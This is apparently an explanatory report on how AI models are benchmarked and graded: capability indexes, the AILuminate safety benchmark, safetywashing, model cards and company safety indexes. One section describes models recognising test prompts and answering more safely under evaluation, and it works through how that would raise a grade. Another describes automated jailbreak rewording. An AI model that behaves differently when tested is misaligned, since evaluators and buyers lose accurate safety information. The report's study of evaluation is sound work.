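Open-weight models also did respectably on some private tests. *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (杨, 2026) reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 28% on FrontierCode and Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 25.7%, although Argon was 18 points ahead on the whole index. The difference of about three tasks is too small to show that DeepSeek is better at coding, but the result gives no sign that open-weight models are especially weak on private tasks. In September, GLM-5.3 had also narrowly beaten OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on AutomationBench's private tasks.

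An earlier revision had a similar effect. In late April, Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) put Kimi K2.6 at 54 and GPT-5.5 at 60. In June, version 4.1 gave more weight to agents' work, and the same two models scored 43 and 55 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The gap doubled, although private tests made up only 20% of the new version's weight. By mid-July a newer model, Kimi K3, was within three points of the leader (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

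The change in the mix therefore probably explains most of the wider gap, though some scores may still be inflated. Terminal-Bench-Science was so new that developers had had little time to train for it, so we can infer little about contamination from its being public. Kimi fell from first place on Terminal-Bench 4.0 to 34% on the science version, which could be because Moonshot trained the model for the older test or just because the model is weak at science.

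Totals from different versions of the index are not comparable, as the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka explains, so a 12-point gap in version 5 cannot be read as four times a 3-point gap in version 4.3. Raschka instead measured the gap in time, using a second index that Artificial Analysis launched alongside version 5 to track models on one continuous scale. For each open-weight model, Raschka looked for the first proprietary model to have reached the same score. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind on its release and Kimi K3 had been 95 days behind, according to HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*. By this measure Moonshot was catching up, although the main index showed a widening gap. Any inflation in the underlying test scores would affect this measure too, and the delay varies by subject. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that the best open-weight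 model was six to seven months behind in cybersecurity.

### Epoch AI's statistical scale

Frequent new versions make it harder to track progress over several years. Globaia, which publishes a dashboard on AI, stopped using the Intelligence Index for its chart in November 2026 because version 5 had re-scored only the newest models. It switched to the Epoch Capabilities Index, which is produced by Epoch AI, the organisation behind FrontierMath.

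Epoch AI uses scores from dozens of benchmarks to estimate how capable each model is, how difficult each test is and how steeply scores on the test rise with capability, rather than setting weights by hand. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the technique, item response theory, comes from educational testing, where it allows comparisons between students who took different exams. Suppose one model took only an easy test and another only a hard one. The scores of a third model that took both show how much harder the second test is, which puts the first two models on the same scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind Epoch AI's index, uses such overlaps to link tests of very different difficulty.

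The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI fixed Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and the scale has no maximum. Epoch AI calculated that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, a two-point lead represents about seven weeks of progress, but it may also be noise. The 90% interval for OpenAI's o3, for example, runs from 145.3 to 148.5.

Epoch AI still has to choose which benchmarks to include, and this choice affects the ranking much as weights do. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that GPT-6 Astra led the overall index with 166 points to Fable 5.1's 164, but Fable led by 167 to 164 on software engineering tests alone. Adding enough software tests could therefore put Fable ahead overall. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* discloses that the index relies on developers' self-reported scores for some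 older tests, including MMLU.

A statistical scale doesn't keep old scores fixed either. Epoch AI recalculates the whole index as it adds models and tests, and Fable 5.1's score rose from 164 in Lee's comparison to 166 by 23 October. Scores can therefore change without a new version number to mark the change.

### Testing the index against real work

In October 2026 Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles, and graded the results by the standards it applies to its staff. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65%. They point out that benchmarks often include only work that is easy to grade.

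Results for newer models were less even in November. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were roughly tied at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, but on Epoch AI's own work Fable averaged 82% and Astra 65%. Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models tested met the standard for employees on any task. Astra's average matched its predecessor's from a month earlier.

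This is good evidence that models tied on a composite index can perform very differently on a particular employer's tasks, but weaker evidence that Fable is the better worker in general. With only 11 tasks, full marks instead of zero on two of them would raise the average by 18 points. A research organisation's tasks are also unlike those of a law firm or a factory.

Another composite, GDPx from the research firm SemiAnalysis, ranked Astra first that month despite Astra's poor results in software engineering. GDPx has 206 tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, biology and finance. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) chose fields where they expect AI to matter most and deliberately left out others, such as government and real estate. Fable 5.2 led the Intelligence Index with 65 points, so a buyer could have cited a November ranking to justify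 choosing either model.

### Who uses the indexes and who pays for them

Developers and corporate buyers watch Artificial Analysis' rankings closely, according to VentureBeat. PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* describes the Intelligence Index as a scorecard that Anthropic and Google cite. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* notes that OpenAI included the index in its launch charts for GPT-6.2. The index's influence on purchases is harder to trace than its well-documented use in marketing.

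The headline scores usually come from the highest effort setting, where a model reasons longest and costs most. Fable 5.2's lead disappeared at the next setting down, where Mowshowitz found the leading models tied at 62. In version 5, Opus 5.5 scored 58 at maximum effort and 35 at low effort, which cost about a tenth as much. GPT-6.1 Sol came within four points of Opus's best score at an eighth of the price, so a buyer who looked only at first place could pay far more for a small and uncertain gain.

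Artificial Analysis publishes the index for free. It earns money from subscriptions to more detailed data and from private testing for companies, including AI developers. SemiAnalysis also sells subscriptions and put its November results behind a paywall. Epoch AI is a non-profit that depends on grants and commissioned work, such as the FrontierMath problems that OpenAI paid for.

Some of the companies that write the component tests also sell products or services. FrontierCode, which makes up 15% of the Intelligence Index, comes from Cognition, which sells a coding agent. AutomationBench comes from Zapier, which sells workflow automation, and GDP.pdf comes from Surge AI, which supplies training feedback to AI developers. Artificial Analysis runs these tests itself, so the companies don't report the scores, but they decide what counts as good work on a quarter of the index.

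## AILuminate and other safety benchmarks

AILuminate is a benchmark that grades chatbots by how often they give harmful answers. MLCommons, a non-profit consortium known for tests of how fast computers train and run AI models, released version 1.0 on 4 December 2024. Its president, Peter Mattson, said that companies putting AI into their products had "no standardized way of evaluating product safety", according to insideHPC's *MLCommons Launches LLM Safety Benchmark* (2024).

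Many safety tests already existed, but developers rarely reported the same ones. *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey that counted 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018, only 12 of which evaluators had used on leading models by March 2024. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) calls its benchmark the first complete industry standard for AI product safety, though this was more a goal than a description because the benchmark was new.

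### What counts as a harmful answer

The benchmark covers 12 hazard categories. Five involve physical harm: violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, and weapons such as nerve gas. Another five are nonviolent crimes, hate, defamation, privacy and intellectual property. The last two, sexual content and specialised advice, are harmful only in some settings, so a tester can leave them out.

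In the crime categories, an answer breaks the rules if it enables, encourages or endorses the crime. A chatbot may write a scene in which one bank robber urges another on, but it may not urge the user to rob a bank.

The rule for medical, legal, financial and electoral advice is less convincing because it requires a disclaimer but does not require the advice to be right. A chatbot can pass after recommending the wrong dose of a drug if it also tells the user to see a doctor, and fail after correctly explaining how to vote if it adds no caution or link to an official source.

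### Hidden prompts and automated judges

Three contractors supplied 24,000 prompts, which MLCommons divided at random into a practice set and an official set, each with 1,000 prompts per category. In some prompts the user asks outright for harmful help, and in others the user knows a little about AI safety and offers an excuse, such as being a safety researcher. The official prompts are confidential. Ghosh and colleagues published 10% of the practice set and offered the rest on request, but on its website MLCommons describes all 12,000 practice prompts as public.

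MLCommons also has rules against gaming the test. A developer may not tune a system to refuse the listed topics, and the system it advertises must have the same weights, instructions and safety filters as the one tested. Arena had no such requirement when Meta entered its customised Llama 4 model. Breaking MLCommons's rules, even by accident, can lead to a permanent ban.

A group of language models judges the answers, and people check a small sample. MLCommons keeps the judges' identities secret because a developer could otherwise use them as a filter and get a perfect score for a system that isn't perfectly safe. It trained some of the judges on answers that three people had each labelled as acceptable or not, using the majority label.

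Each judge estimates the probability p that an answer belongs to each of the two classes. The benchmark measures the judge's doubt by its entropy,

H = −Σ p log p

which, with logarithms to base 2, is 1 when the judge is split 50–50 and 0.08 when it is 99% sure. Moving a threshold on this number makes a judge stricter or more lenient. MLCommons gave priority to catching harmful answers, so the judges also flag many harmless ones.

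Raw agreement with human raters can overstate how good a judge is when harmful answers are rare. If 2% of answers are harmful, a judge that calls every answer safe agrees with human raters 98% of the time. That judge would score zero on a statistic that corrects for chance agreement. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, surveyed 55 papers on evaluating AI agents and found that 26 reported no such statistic. Caban picked the papers to illustrate the main ways evaluations fail, so the proportion may not hold for the whole field.

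### A worked grade

The score S is the percentage of answers that the judges flag as harmful. For every grade except Excellent, MLCommons divides it by the score of a reference system:

S* = S(system) / S(reference)

MLCommons takes the two safest models with fewer than 15 billion parameters and relatively open weights, and uses the worse of their scores as the reference. Suppose the reference score is 240 harmful answers to the 12,000 official prompts, or 2%. The published scale then works out as follows.

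| Grade | Rule | Harmful answers out of 12,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | S of 0.1% or less | 0–12 |
| Very Good | S* of 0.5 or less | 13–120 |
| Good | S* between 0.5 and 1.5 | 121–359 |
| Fair | S* from 1.5 to just under 3 | 360–719 |
| Poor | S* of 3 or more | 720 or more |

A chatbot with 180 harmful answers has a score of 1.5%. If that is 0.75 times the reference score, the chatbot earns a grade of Good, meaning it is about as safe as the best small models that anyone can download. If those models improve and the reference falls to 120 harmful answers, the same chatbot's ratio rises to 1.5 and its grade drops to Fair. Ghosh and colleagues want the standard to rise in this way, but a buyer can't compare grades from different years without checking which reference was used for each.

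The overall grade can also hide a serious weakness. If all 180 harmful answers were responses to the 1,000 prompts about child sexual exploitation, the system would fail on 18% of those prompts and its overall grade would still be Good. MLCommons also publishes a grade for each hazard, and the grade for child sexual exploitation would be Poor if the reference failed on 2% of the same prompts.

The judges' false alarms pull the ratio towards 1, although Ghosh and colleagues argue that they do limited damage because they raise the reference's score too. Suppose a chatbot's true rate of harmful answers is 0.5% and the reference's is 2%. The ratio is 0.25 and the grade is Very Good. If the judges wrongly flag 1% of harmless answers, the measured rates become 1.495% and 2.98%, so the ratio rises to 0.502 and the grade falls to Good. At that rate of false alarms, the judges would record about 120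 violations even for a perfectly safe chatbot, ten times the limit for Excellent.

### Deliberate attacks

The official prompts don't simulate an expert who keeps rewording a request until the model complies. In a preliminary study for MLCommons, the testing company PRISM Eval used software that did this automatically. The effectiveness of the software's prompts rose from 8% to 78% in fewer than five steps.

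MLCommons later built a separate jailbreak benchmark, which measures how much a model's safety score drops when users try to get around its safeguards. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), most models in the trial version scored Good or Very Good under normal conditions. Nearly every score fell under attack, in some cases by a full grade or more. MLCommons identified the models only by number, so buyers can't use the results to choose between them.

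### The consortium, its sponsors and the formal standards

According to MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security*, people from more than 80 organisations have worked in the group behind AILuminate. These organisations include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, along with universities, the research organisation RAND and the non-profit SaferAI. The group was open to anyone and settled design questions, such as which hazards to cover, by consensus. The AI Verify Foundation, which belongs to a Singapore government agency, helped develop the benchmark.

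This process was more open than the development of most AI benchmarks, but it had no public comment period, which Ghosh and colleagues list among its limitations. They also acknowledge that the team, although international, wrote the prompts and rules to fit US cultural norms.

Sponsors help pay for AILuminate, and sponsoring companies could choose to have their systems included in the first published results. The same results included models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI because of public interest in them. Nothing suggests that sponsorship improved a system's grade.

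AILuminate's place in formal standards is modest. In late 2025 MLCommons reported that two ISO/IEC standards on testing AI, 42119-2 and 42119-3, had reached the publication stage and cited its benchmarks as examples. These citations do not oblige anyone to run the benchmarks. MLCommons was also contributing to two unfinished standards, 42119-8, on what makes a good benchmark, and 42003, on how to apply ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI within an organisation. The work on 42003 could matter more, since 36% of organisations in a survey for the AI Index named 42001 as an influence on their responsible AI practices.

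In February 2026 MLCommons (2026) announced an assurance programme backed by Google, Microsoft, Qualcomm and the accounting firm KPMG. It planned a testing service for developers, a simple risk label for buyers and a framework for other languages and industries. Developers would use practice tests to guide changes to a model, then take an official test for a verified result. MLCommons would therefore both help developers improve their scores and publish those scores, as Arena does with its paid evaluations.

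### Safety scores that track capability

A model's safety score can rise even if its developer has done no work on safety. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) studied how often this might happen. The title refers to presenting gains in general capability as gains in safety. Dan Hendrycks, who led the work on MMLU, was the senior author.

The researchers collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability tests, including MMLU, and put the scores on a common scale. They used principal component analysis to find the weighting of the tests that best separates the models. The resulting capability score captured about 71% of the variation in the models' scores. They then checked whether each safety test ranked the models in the same order as this capability score.

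For that last step they used Spearman's rank correlation. With n models and no ties, it is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a model's two ranks. If five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on safety, the squared differences add up to 4 and the correlation is 80%.

Ren and colleagues treated a correlation with capability below 40% as low. The correlation was 78.7% for MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversations then in common use as an alignment test, and 62.1% for Arena. The capability tests correlated with one another at 67.5% on average, so by this measure MT-Bench behaved like another capability test. Both alignment tests correlated about as closely with the computing power used in training as with capability.

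These two results are unsurprising because both tests reward answers people like, and people like competent answers. Ren and colleagues reported high correlations for many other safety benchmarks and found it hard to predict which ones. The estimates are also imprecise. With 26 models, a 95% interval for Arena's 62.1% runs from roughly 30% to 80%, so the true figure could be below Ren and colleagues' threshold for a low correlation.

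A safety test can still be useful if its scores correlate highly with capability. If more capable models misunderstand fewer instructions, their users are safer from that kind of mistake. But a high score on such a test is not evidence that the developer made a special effort on safety. To support that claim, the developer would have to show that its model is safer than others of similar ability. Ren and colleagues recommend that every new safety benchmark report its correlation with capability.

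Scores on tests of whether models refuse harmful requests seem to depend less on capability. In AILuminate results reproduced in the 2026 AI Index, Google's small Gemma 2 9B and Anthropic's much more capable Claude 3.5 Sonnet both earned a grade of Very Good, although only Claude had external safety filters. The AI Index also describes a 2024 comparison of 11 models in which Llama 2 7B scored 0.98 for avoiding toxic output and Mistral 7B scored 0.39. On Ren and colleagues' capability scale, the chat version of Llama 2 7B scored well below the Mistral model.

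Safety tests also become saturated. Most models released in 2024 and 2025 score between 0.90 and 0.98 on HELM Safety, a collection of five tests, according to Stanford HAI. Those scores may have risen because of safety work or just general progress.

### Models that recognise a test

A model that can tell it is being tested might behave better than it would with a real user. Elham Tabassi, a measurement expert at the Brookings Institution, said at a 2026 event on the AI Index that some systems behave differently under evaluation than in ordinary use (Zweifel-Keegan, *A view from DC*). Arena gave the same concern as a reason for basing its alignment index for agents on real sessions. Neither quantified the effect, so there is little evidence of how much it changes safety grades.

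A modest effect from recognising test prompts would be enough to change a chatbot's AILuminate grade. Suppose a chatbot and the reference system both give harmful answers to 2% of ordinary requests, which would earn the chatbot a Good. If the chatbot recognised three-quarters of the official prompts as a test and answered all of those safely, its rate of harmful answers would fall to 0.5%. Its grade would rise to Very Good if the reference system's rate stayed the same.

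Keeping the prompts hidden doesn't solve this, because a model can recognise a question's type even if it has never seen that question. AILuminate's prompts may be fairly easy to recognise. Contractors wrote them to fit specific hazard categories, each is a single message with no earlier conversation, and in some the user claims to be an AI safety researcher.

MLCommons has a checklist of ways its benchmark could mislead people. It began with problems in the 2024 trial version and grew into *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025), a method for scoring the weaknesses of benchmarks in general. The checklist published with version 1.0 shows that MLCommons neither took prompts from systems in real use nor compared its official prompts with them. Ghosh and colleagues say that using real conversations would have been almost impossible because of privacy and the nature of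 the requests. That is a good reason, but without that data, it is unclear whether the models would behave the same way outside the test.

### What developers publish

The 2026 AI Index shows that developers are far from reporting safety in a common way. It checked which results the developers of seven leading models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5, had reported on nine capability benchmarks and nine safety and responsible AI benchmarks. The developers had reported 36 of the 63 possible capability results, but only 5 of the 63 on safety and responsible AI. Three of those five were for Claude Opus 4.5, and four models had none.

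The table probably exaggerates the difference in effort. Stanford HAI notes that the companies also test safety internally and hire people to attack their models, but rarely publish the results in a form that outsiders can compare. Stanford HAI chose the nine safety tests itself and did not include AILuminate. Some of the nine were old or nearly saturated, which gives developers a legitimate reason not to report them.

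Still, a buyer could compare most of these models on GPQA or SWE-bench Verified but almost none on resistance to misuse. Part of the reason is technical, since a fairness test for hiring software may be of little use for hospital software. Marketing probably matters too, because a high coding score helps sell a model, while a safety score mostly attracts attention when it is bad.

### Whether to have a common grade

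MLCommons compares AILuminate to crash-test ratings for cars, and says that in one large market the share of vehicles with five stars rose from almost nothing to more than 86% over several decades. A common grade could put similar pressure on AI developers, and it would help small companies that can't afford their own safety testers. Even an imperfect test with hidden prompts and fixed rules is better for this purpose than results that each developer has chosen for itself.

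One weakness of the comparison with crash tests is that a car has to work to pass one, whereas a chatbot that refused every request would earn an Excellent from AILuminate, which counts only harmful answers. Other tests try to correct for this. Scale AI's *Fortress* pairs each malicious prompt with a harmless one and reports separate scores for risk and needless refusals. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), which introduced a Safety Index on 1 December, combines refusals of harmful requests and answers to harmless ones into a single score. The index gives more weight to refusals of harmful requests, which affects the ranking, as the weights in Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index do.

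People also agree less about what AI safety means than about what it means to survive a crash. MLCommons' leaders called safety "inherently subjective, contextual, and contested" in IEEE Spectrum's *Announcing a Benchmark for AI Safety*. The new Safety Index therefore tests only harms that nearly everyone condemns, and leaves out bias, manipulation and most privacy questions. This makes the score easier to defend, but it covers less than the index's name suggests. The index is based on a list of risks developed by NVIDIA and Microsoft, which both make AI models, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models*.

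Many real requests are also ambiguous. Scale AI worked with a US government centre to develop DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions about methods that could make either useful or dangerous substances. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that models often answered even when they identified the danger, and that whether they answered did not depend on how the risk compared with the benefit. Simply counting refusals would not detect this failure of judgement.

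Ghosh and colleagues intend the overall grade to help non-experts with yes-or-no questions such as whether to buy or release a system, but they warn that no evaluation can guarantee safety. The grade is better suited to rejecting systems than to approving them. A grade of Poor from a well-run test is a strong reason not to buy a chatbot, because it means the chatbot often gives harmful answers to people who make little effort to get them. A grade of Very Good provides little evidence of how safe a system is in long conversations, against expert attackers or as an agent acting without supervision.

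The benefits of a common grade also depend on developers and buyers using the same one. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, grades more than 40 models from A to F and also considers transparency and reputation. With several such schemes in use, a developer can advertise whichever result looks best.

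## Model cards and the indexes that grade companies

Developers who publish safety results usually put them in a model card. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed this kind of document for much simpler systems, such as software that detects smiles in photographs. Frontier developers have since adapted it to report on dangerous abilities. Two public indexes now grade companies partly on what they disclose, and California requires a basic version of the card.

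### The original proposal

Mitchell and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, were responding to failures discovered only after companies had released their models. Commercial face-recognition systems, for example, made more errors on darker-skinned women than on other groups, and buyers could not have learned this from the documentation.

"Model Cards for Model Reporting" asked developers to publish one or two pages with nine sections: model details, intended use, factors, metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats and recommendations. The intended use section would also list uses the model was not built for. The factors section would name the groups of people, the equipment and the surroundings that might change the results.

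The most demanding request was for results broken down by group and by combinations of groups. Suppose a developer tests a face detector on 400 lighter-skinned men, 400 lighter-skinned women, 150 darker-skinned men and 50 darker-skinned women. The detector misses 30% of the darker-skinned women and 2% of everyone else. Its error rate is 3.4% overall, 5.1% for all women and 9% for all darker-skinned people, so even a card with separate results for sex and skin colour would hide most of the problem. Reliable figures for combined groups also require large test sets. With only 50 darker-skinned women, the 95% confidence interval around the 30% figure runs from about 17% to 43%.

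Mitchell and colleagues took the idea partly from a failed 1976 lawsuit by Black women against General Motors. The judges saw no discrimination because the company hired many women as secretaries and many Black people for factory work, but the secretaries were white and the factory workers were men.

To allow for business secrets, the proposal did not require companies to reveal proprietary training techniques, and Mitchell and colleagues accepted that details of the training data might be impossible to provide.

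### What frontier developers report now

People use a general-purpose chatbot for thousands of tasks, so a short list of intended uses and relevant groups no longer describes it well, as it could a single-purpose system such as a smile detector. Leading developers' system cards now devote considerable space to tests of whether a model could help someone cause a catastrophe.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) uses these cards as evidence. It credits Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind with documenting their tests for dangerous abilities and their work with outside testers. The companies also test "helpful-only" versions of their models, which lack the usual training to refuse, and add scaffolds to find the most these versions can do. Other companies report much less. One reviewer found "gaping holes" in xAI's assessment, which had no data on whether its model could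 carry out AI research.

Even detailed cards leave out information that a buyer would need to check the scores. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) examined what 13 companies had disclosed about their main models. Twelve had published results on capabilities, but only AI21 Labs and IBM had released the code and prompts needed to repeat the tests. None adequately disclosed how much the training data overlapped with the test data, so outsiders could not judge how much contamination had affected the scores. Six companies, including Google and OpenAI, earned no points for basic information about the model, such as its size and design.

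Seven companies, including Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia, declined to fill in the researchers' disclosure forms. Wan and colleagues do not name the companies that gave reasons. The reasons were that the company did not consider itself an AI developer, that this kind of transparency did not suit a business selling to other businesses, and that the team was too busy.

Breaking down results by group is no longer central. None of the 100 indicators in Wan and colleagues' index or the 37 in the AI Safety Index is devoted to it, although some of the benchmarks that the AI Safety Index uses include fairness.

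### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index gives a company one point for each of 100 kinds of information, called indicators, that it discloses. Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* says the first edition covered how companies build their models, how the models work and how people use them. In the 2025 edition, 34 indicators concern the data, labour and computing used in development, 30 concern the model and its release, and 36 concern its use and effects. One indicator is whether the company discloses how far it has compressed the version of the model it serves to customers.

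Two researchers score each indicator separately, then resolve any disagreements. In 2025 they agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 decisions. Each company then sees its provisional score and can correct errors or disclose more. These exchanges raised the average score by 9.7 points, to 40.7, so a company's score partly reflects how much effort it puts into responding to the researchers.

| Edition | Companies scored | Companies that submitted a report | Average score | Highest score |
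|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 0 | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | 14 | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | 7 | 40.7 | 95 |

Much of the rise in 2024 came from a change of method. In 2023 the team used only public information, but in 2024 it asked companies to prepare reports, in which they disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. This is good evidence that the index got companies to publish more, at least while they were taking part.

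The fall in 2025 is harder to interpret. Only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same. Fifty-five were new, and the team altered or merged the rest, often to make them stricter. For example, a company could once earn a point for any clear description of several capabilities, but it now has to list those it specifically trained the model to have. Four companies with mostly low scores also joined the index. Without them the 2025 average would have been about 49, so adding them accounts for roughly half of the 17-point fall. Stanford Report (2025) mentions the change of criteria when it gives the two averages, but readers can still easily mistake the comparison for a measure of how much companies' behaviour changed.

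Some companies did become more secretive. AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025. Among the six companies scored in all three editions, Meta and OpenAI fell from first and second in 2023 to last and second-to-last in 2025. Stricter marking alone would not reorder the companies this way, though a different choice of indicators could.

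IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. IBM said its Granite model had cost about $10 million to build. A company with a relatively cheap model may have fewer secrets to protect than one competing at the frontier, but IBM's score shows that a commercial developer can publish nearly everything the researchers ask for. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI finished in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid the bottom of the table but gain little from reaching the top.

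A high score doesn't mean that a company behaves well, because companies can earn points by disclosing bad practices. They can sometimes also earn a point by stating that they lack the requested information and naming the supplier that has it.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades companies on their conduct as well as their disclosure. Its first index, in 2024, covered six companies. Anthropic came top with a C and Meta failed, according to IEEE Spectrum, as quoted in a forum post, *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*. The fourth edition, published in July 2026, covers nine companies. The institute selected them partly by their models' places on Arena's leaderboard, so Arena's voters help decide which companies receive a safety grade.

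| Company | Winter 2025 grade | Summer 2026 grade | Summer 2026 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | D | D− | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | 0.87 |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | 0.33 |

The 37 indicators fall into six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities), governance and accountability, and information sharing. Staff gather public evidence and send companies a 35-question survey. Five of the nine companies answered in 2026. For the first time since the index began, xAI did not answer.

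Seven experts then grade the companies. They include Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and Yi Zeng, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing. Each expert grades only the domains they know and decides how much each indicator should count. The Future of Life Institute averages the experts' grades for each domain, on a scale where A is 4 and F is 0, and then averages the six domain grades.

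Small differences can change a letter grade. OpenAI missed a C+, which starts at 2.3, by 0.02. If five reviewers graded a domain, a grade one step higher from two of them would have been about enough to close the gap. OpenAI has a C in the report's tables but a C+ in one sentence of the text. Each reviewer's grades are confidential, so readers can't tell how much the reviewers disagreed.

Comparisons between editions also need some care because the 2026 edition added indicators on serious incidents and military use to the current harms domain. xAI received an F in that domain, and reviewers cited reports that people had used its Grok chatbot to make sexual images of minors. xAI's lower overall grade may therefore reflect both worse conduct and a broader test. In existential safety, six of the nine companies received an F and none did better than a D+, so the grade barely distinguishes them.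 Fortune (2025) reported similar results in the previous edition and quoted institute president Max Tegmark as saying that reviewers found companies' lack of a plan "jarring".

Two of the ten indicators in one domain give companies credit for cooperating or agreeing with the graders. One credits a company for answering the institute's own survey, and the other for endorsing an October 2025 statement that called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. A careful developer could reasonably oppose such a ban. These two indicators are too few to explain the gap between Anthropic and Mistral, but they mix a company's political position with its safety practice.

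The institute acknowledges it can't verify companies' claims and often can't tell poor safety work from poor disclosure. One reviewer called the domain on current harms "not a fully representative assessment", since benchmarks and reported incidents miss many kinds of harm. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warns buyers that the grades don't certify how safely any particular model performs in use.

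### Better documents or better conduct

Tegmark said the purpose of the first index was "not to shame anybody". Still, a public grade can pressure only companies that care how they look, and their easiest response is usually to publish something, such as a whistleblowing policy, which is easier to do than tolerating a whistleblower.

In the 2026 index, several companies' documents were better than their conduct. Meta's whistleblowing policy earned reasonable marks, but reviewers lowered its grade because the company was enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. They also found that the track records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Alibaba did not match their policies. Five companies had published fuller safety frameworks as legal deadlines approached. Over the same period, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta weakened or dropped pledges to pause development if their models came close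 to specified dangers. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presented this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had replaced it.

Some of the indicators do measure conduct, such as letting outsiders test a model before release or paying people who find flaws in it. Meta rose from sixth to fourth place after running more internal and external tests, and its rewards for finding flaws now cover catastrophic risks. But Meta also faced new laws and pressure from customers, so it is unclear whether the index's grades caused the improvement. A lasting change in a practice that reviewers had criticised would be stronger evidence of the index's influence, especially if companies outside the index had not made it.

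Disclosure can be useful even when conduct has not improved. OpenAI was the only company to explain how its external tests related to its own staff's use of a model, and it admitted that the tests had finished only after a period of broad internal use, which allowed reviewers to criticise the delay. The other companies gave reviewers too little information to do the same. A grader therefore has to penalise silence at least as heavily as a bad answer, or companies will learn to disclose less.

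There is fairly good evidence, particularly from 2024, that the indexes change what companies publish, but only weak evidence that they make companies behave more safely. Unless the law requires them to publish, companies can also stop when they lose interest, as the drop from 14 submitted reports to seven suggests.

### What state laws require

California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. It requires anyone who releases a new or substantially changed frontier model to publish a transparency report by the time of release. The law firm Kilpatrick Townsend (2025) notes that the report may be a system or model card. Large frontier developers have further duties. A separate California law, AB 2013, took effect the same day, according to Terms.Law, and requires developers of generative AI to post documentation about their training data.

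| What California requires companies to publish | Who must publish it | Voluntary practice it resembles |
|---|---|---|
| A report with each new frontier model | All frontier developers | Model cards |
| Summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments and of outside evaluators' part in them | Large frontier developers | Risk sections of system cards |
| A framework for managing catastrophic risk | Large frontier developers | Company policies such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, and pledges made at the 2024 Seoul summit |
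| Documentation of training data (AB 2013) | Developers of generative AI | The training data section of the original model card |

The basic report has to cover much less than the card Mitchell and colleagues proposed. It must give the release date, the languages and kinds of output the model supports, its intended uses, any general restrictions, and a way to contact the developer, which roughly covers two of the original card's nine sections. A smaller frontier developer could comply without publishing any benchmark scores, let alone results by group.

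The framework goes further and must cover ten subjects listed by Mayer Brown (2025), including how the company assesses risks before release, protects unreleased models from theft and manages risks from its own use of them. But the company writes the framework itself, and it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of any material change, according to the statutory text at Counsel Stack. A developer that does so could therefore weaken a pledge to pause and still comply. Companies may also redact trade secrets and security details, but they must explain the redactions as far as they safely can and keep the full text for five years, according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*.

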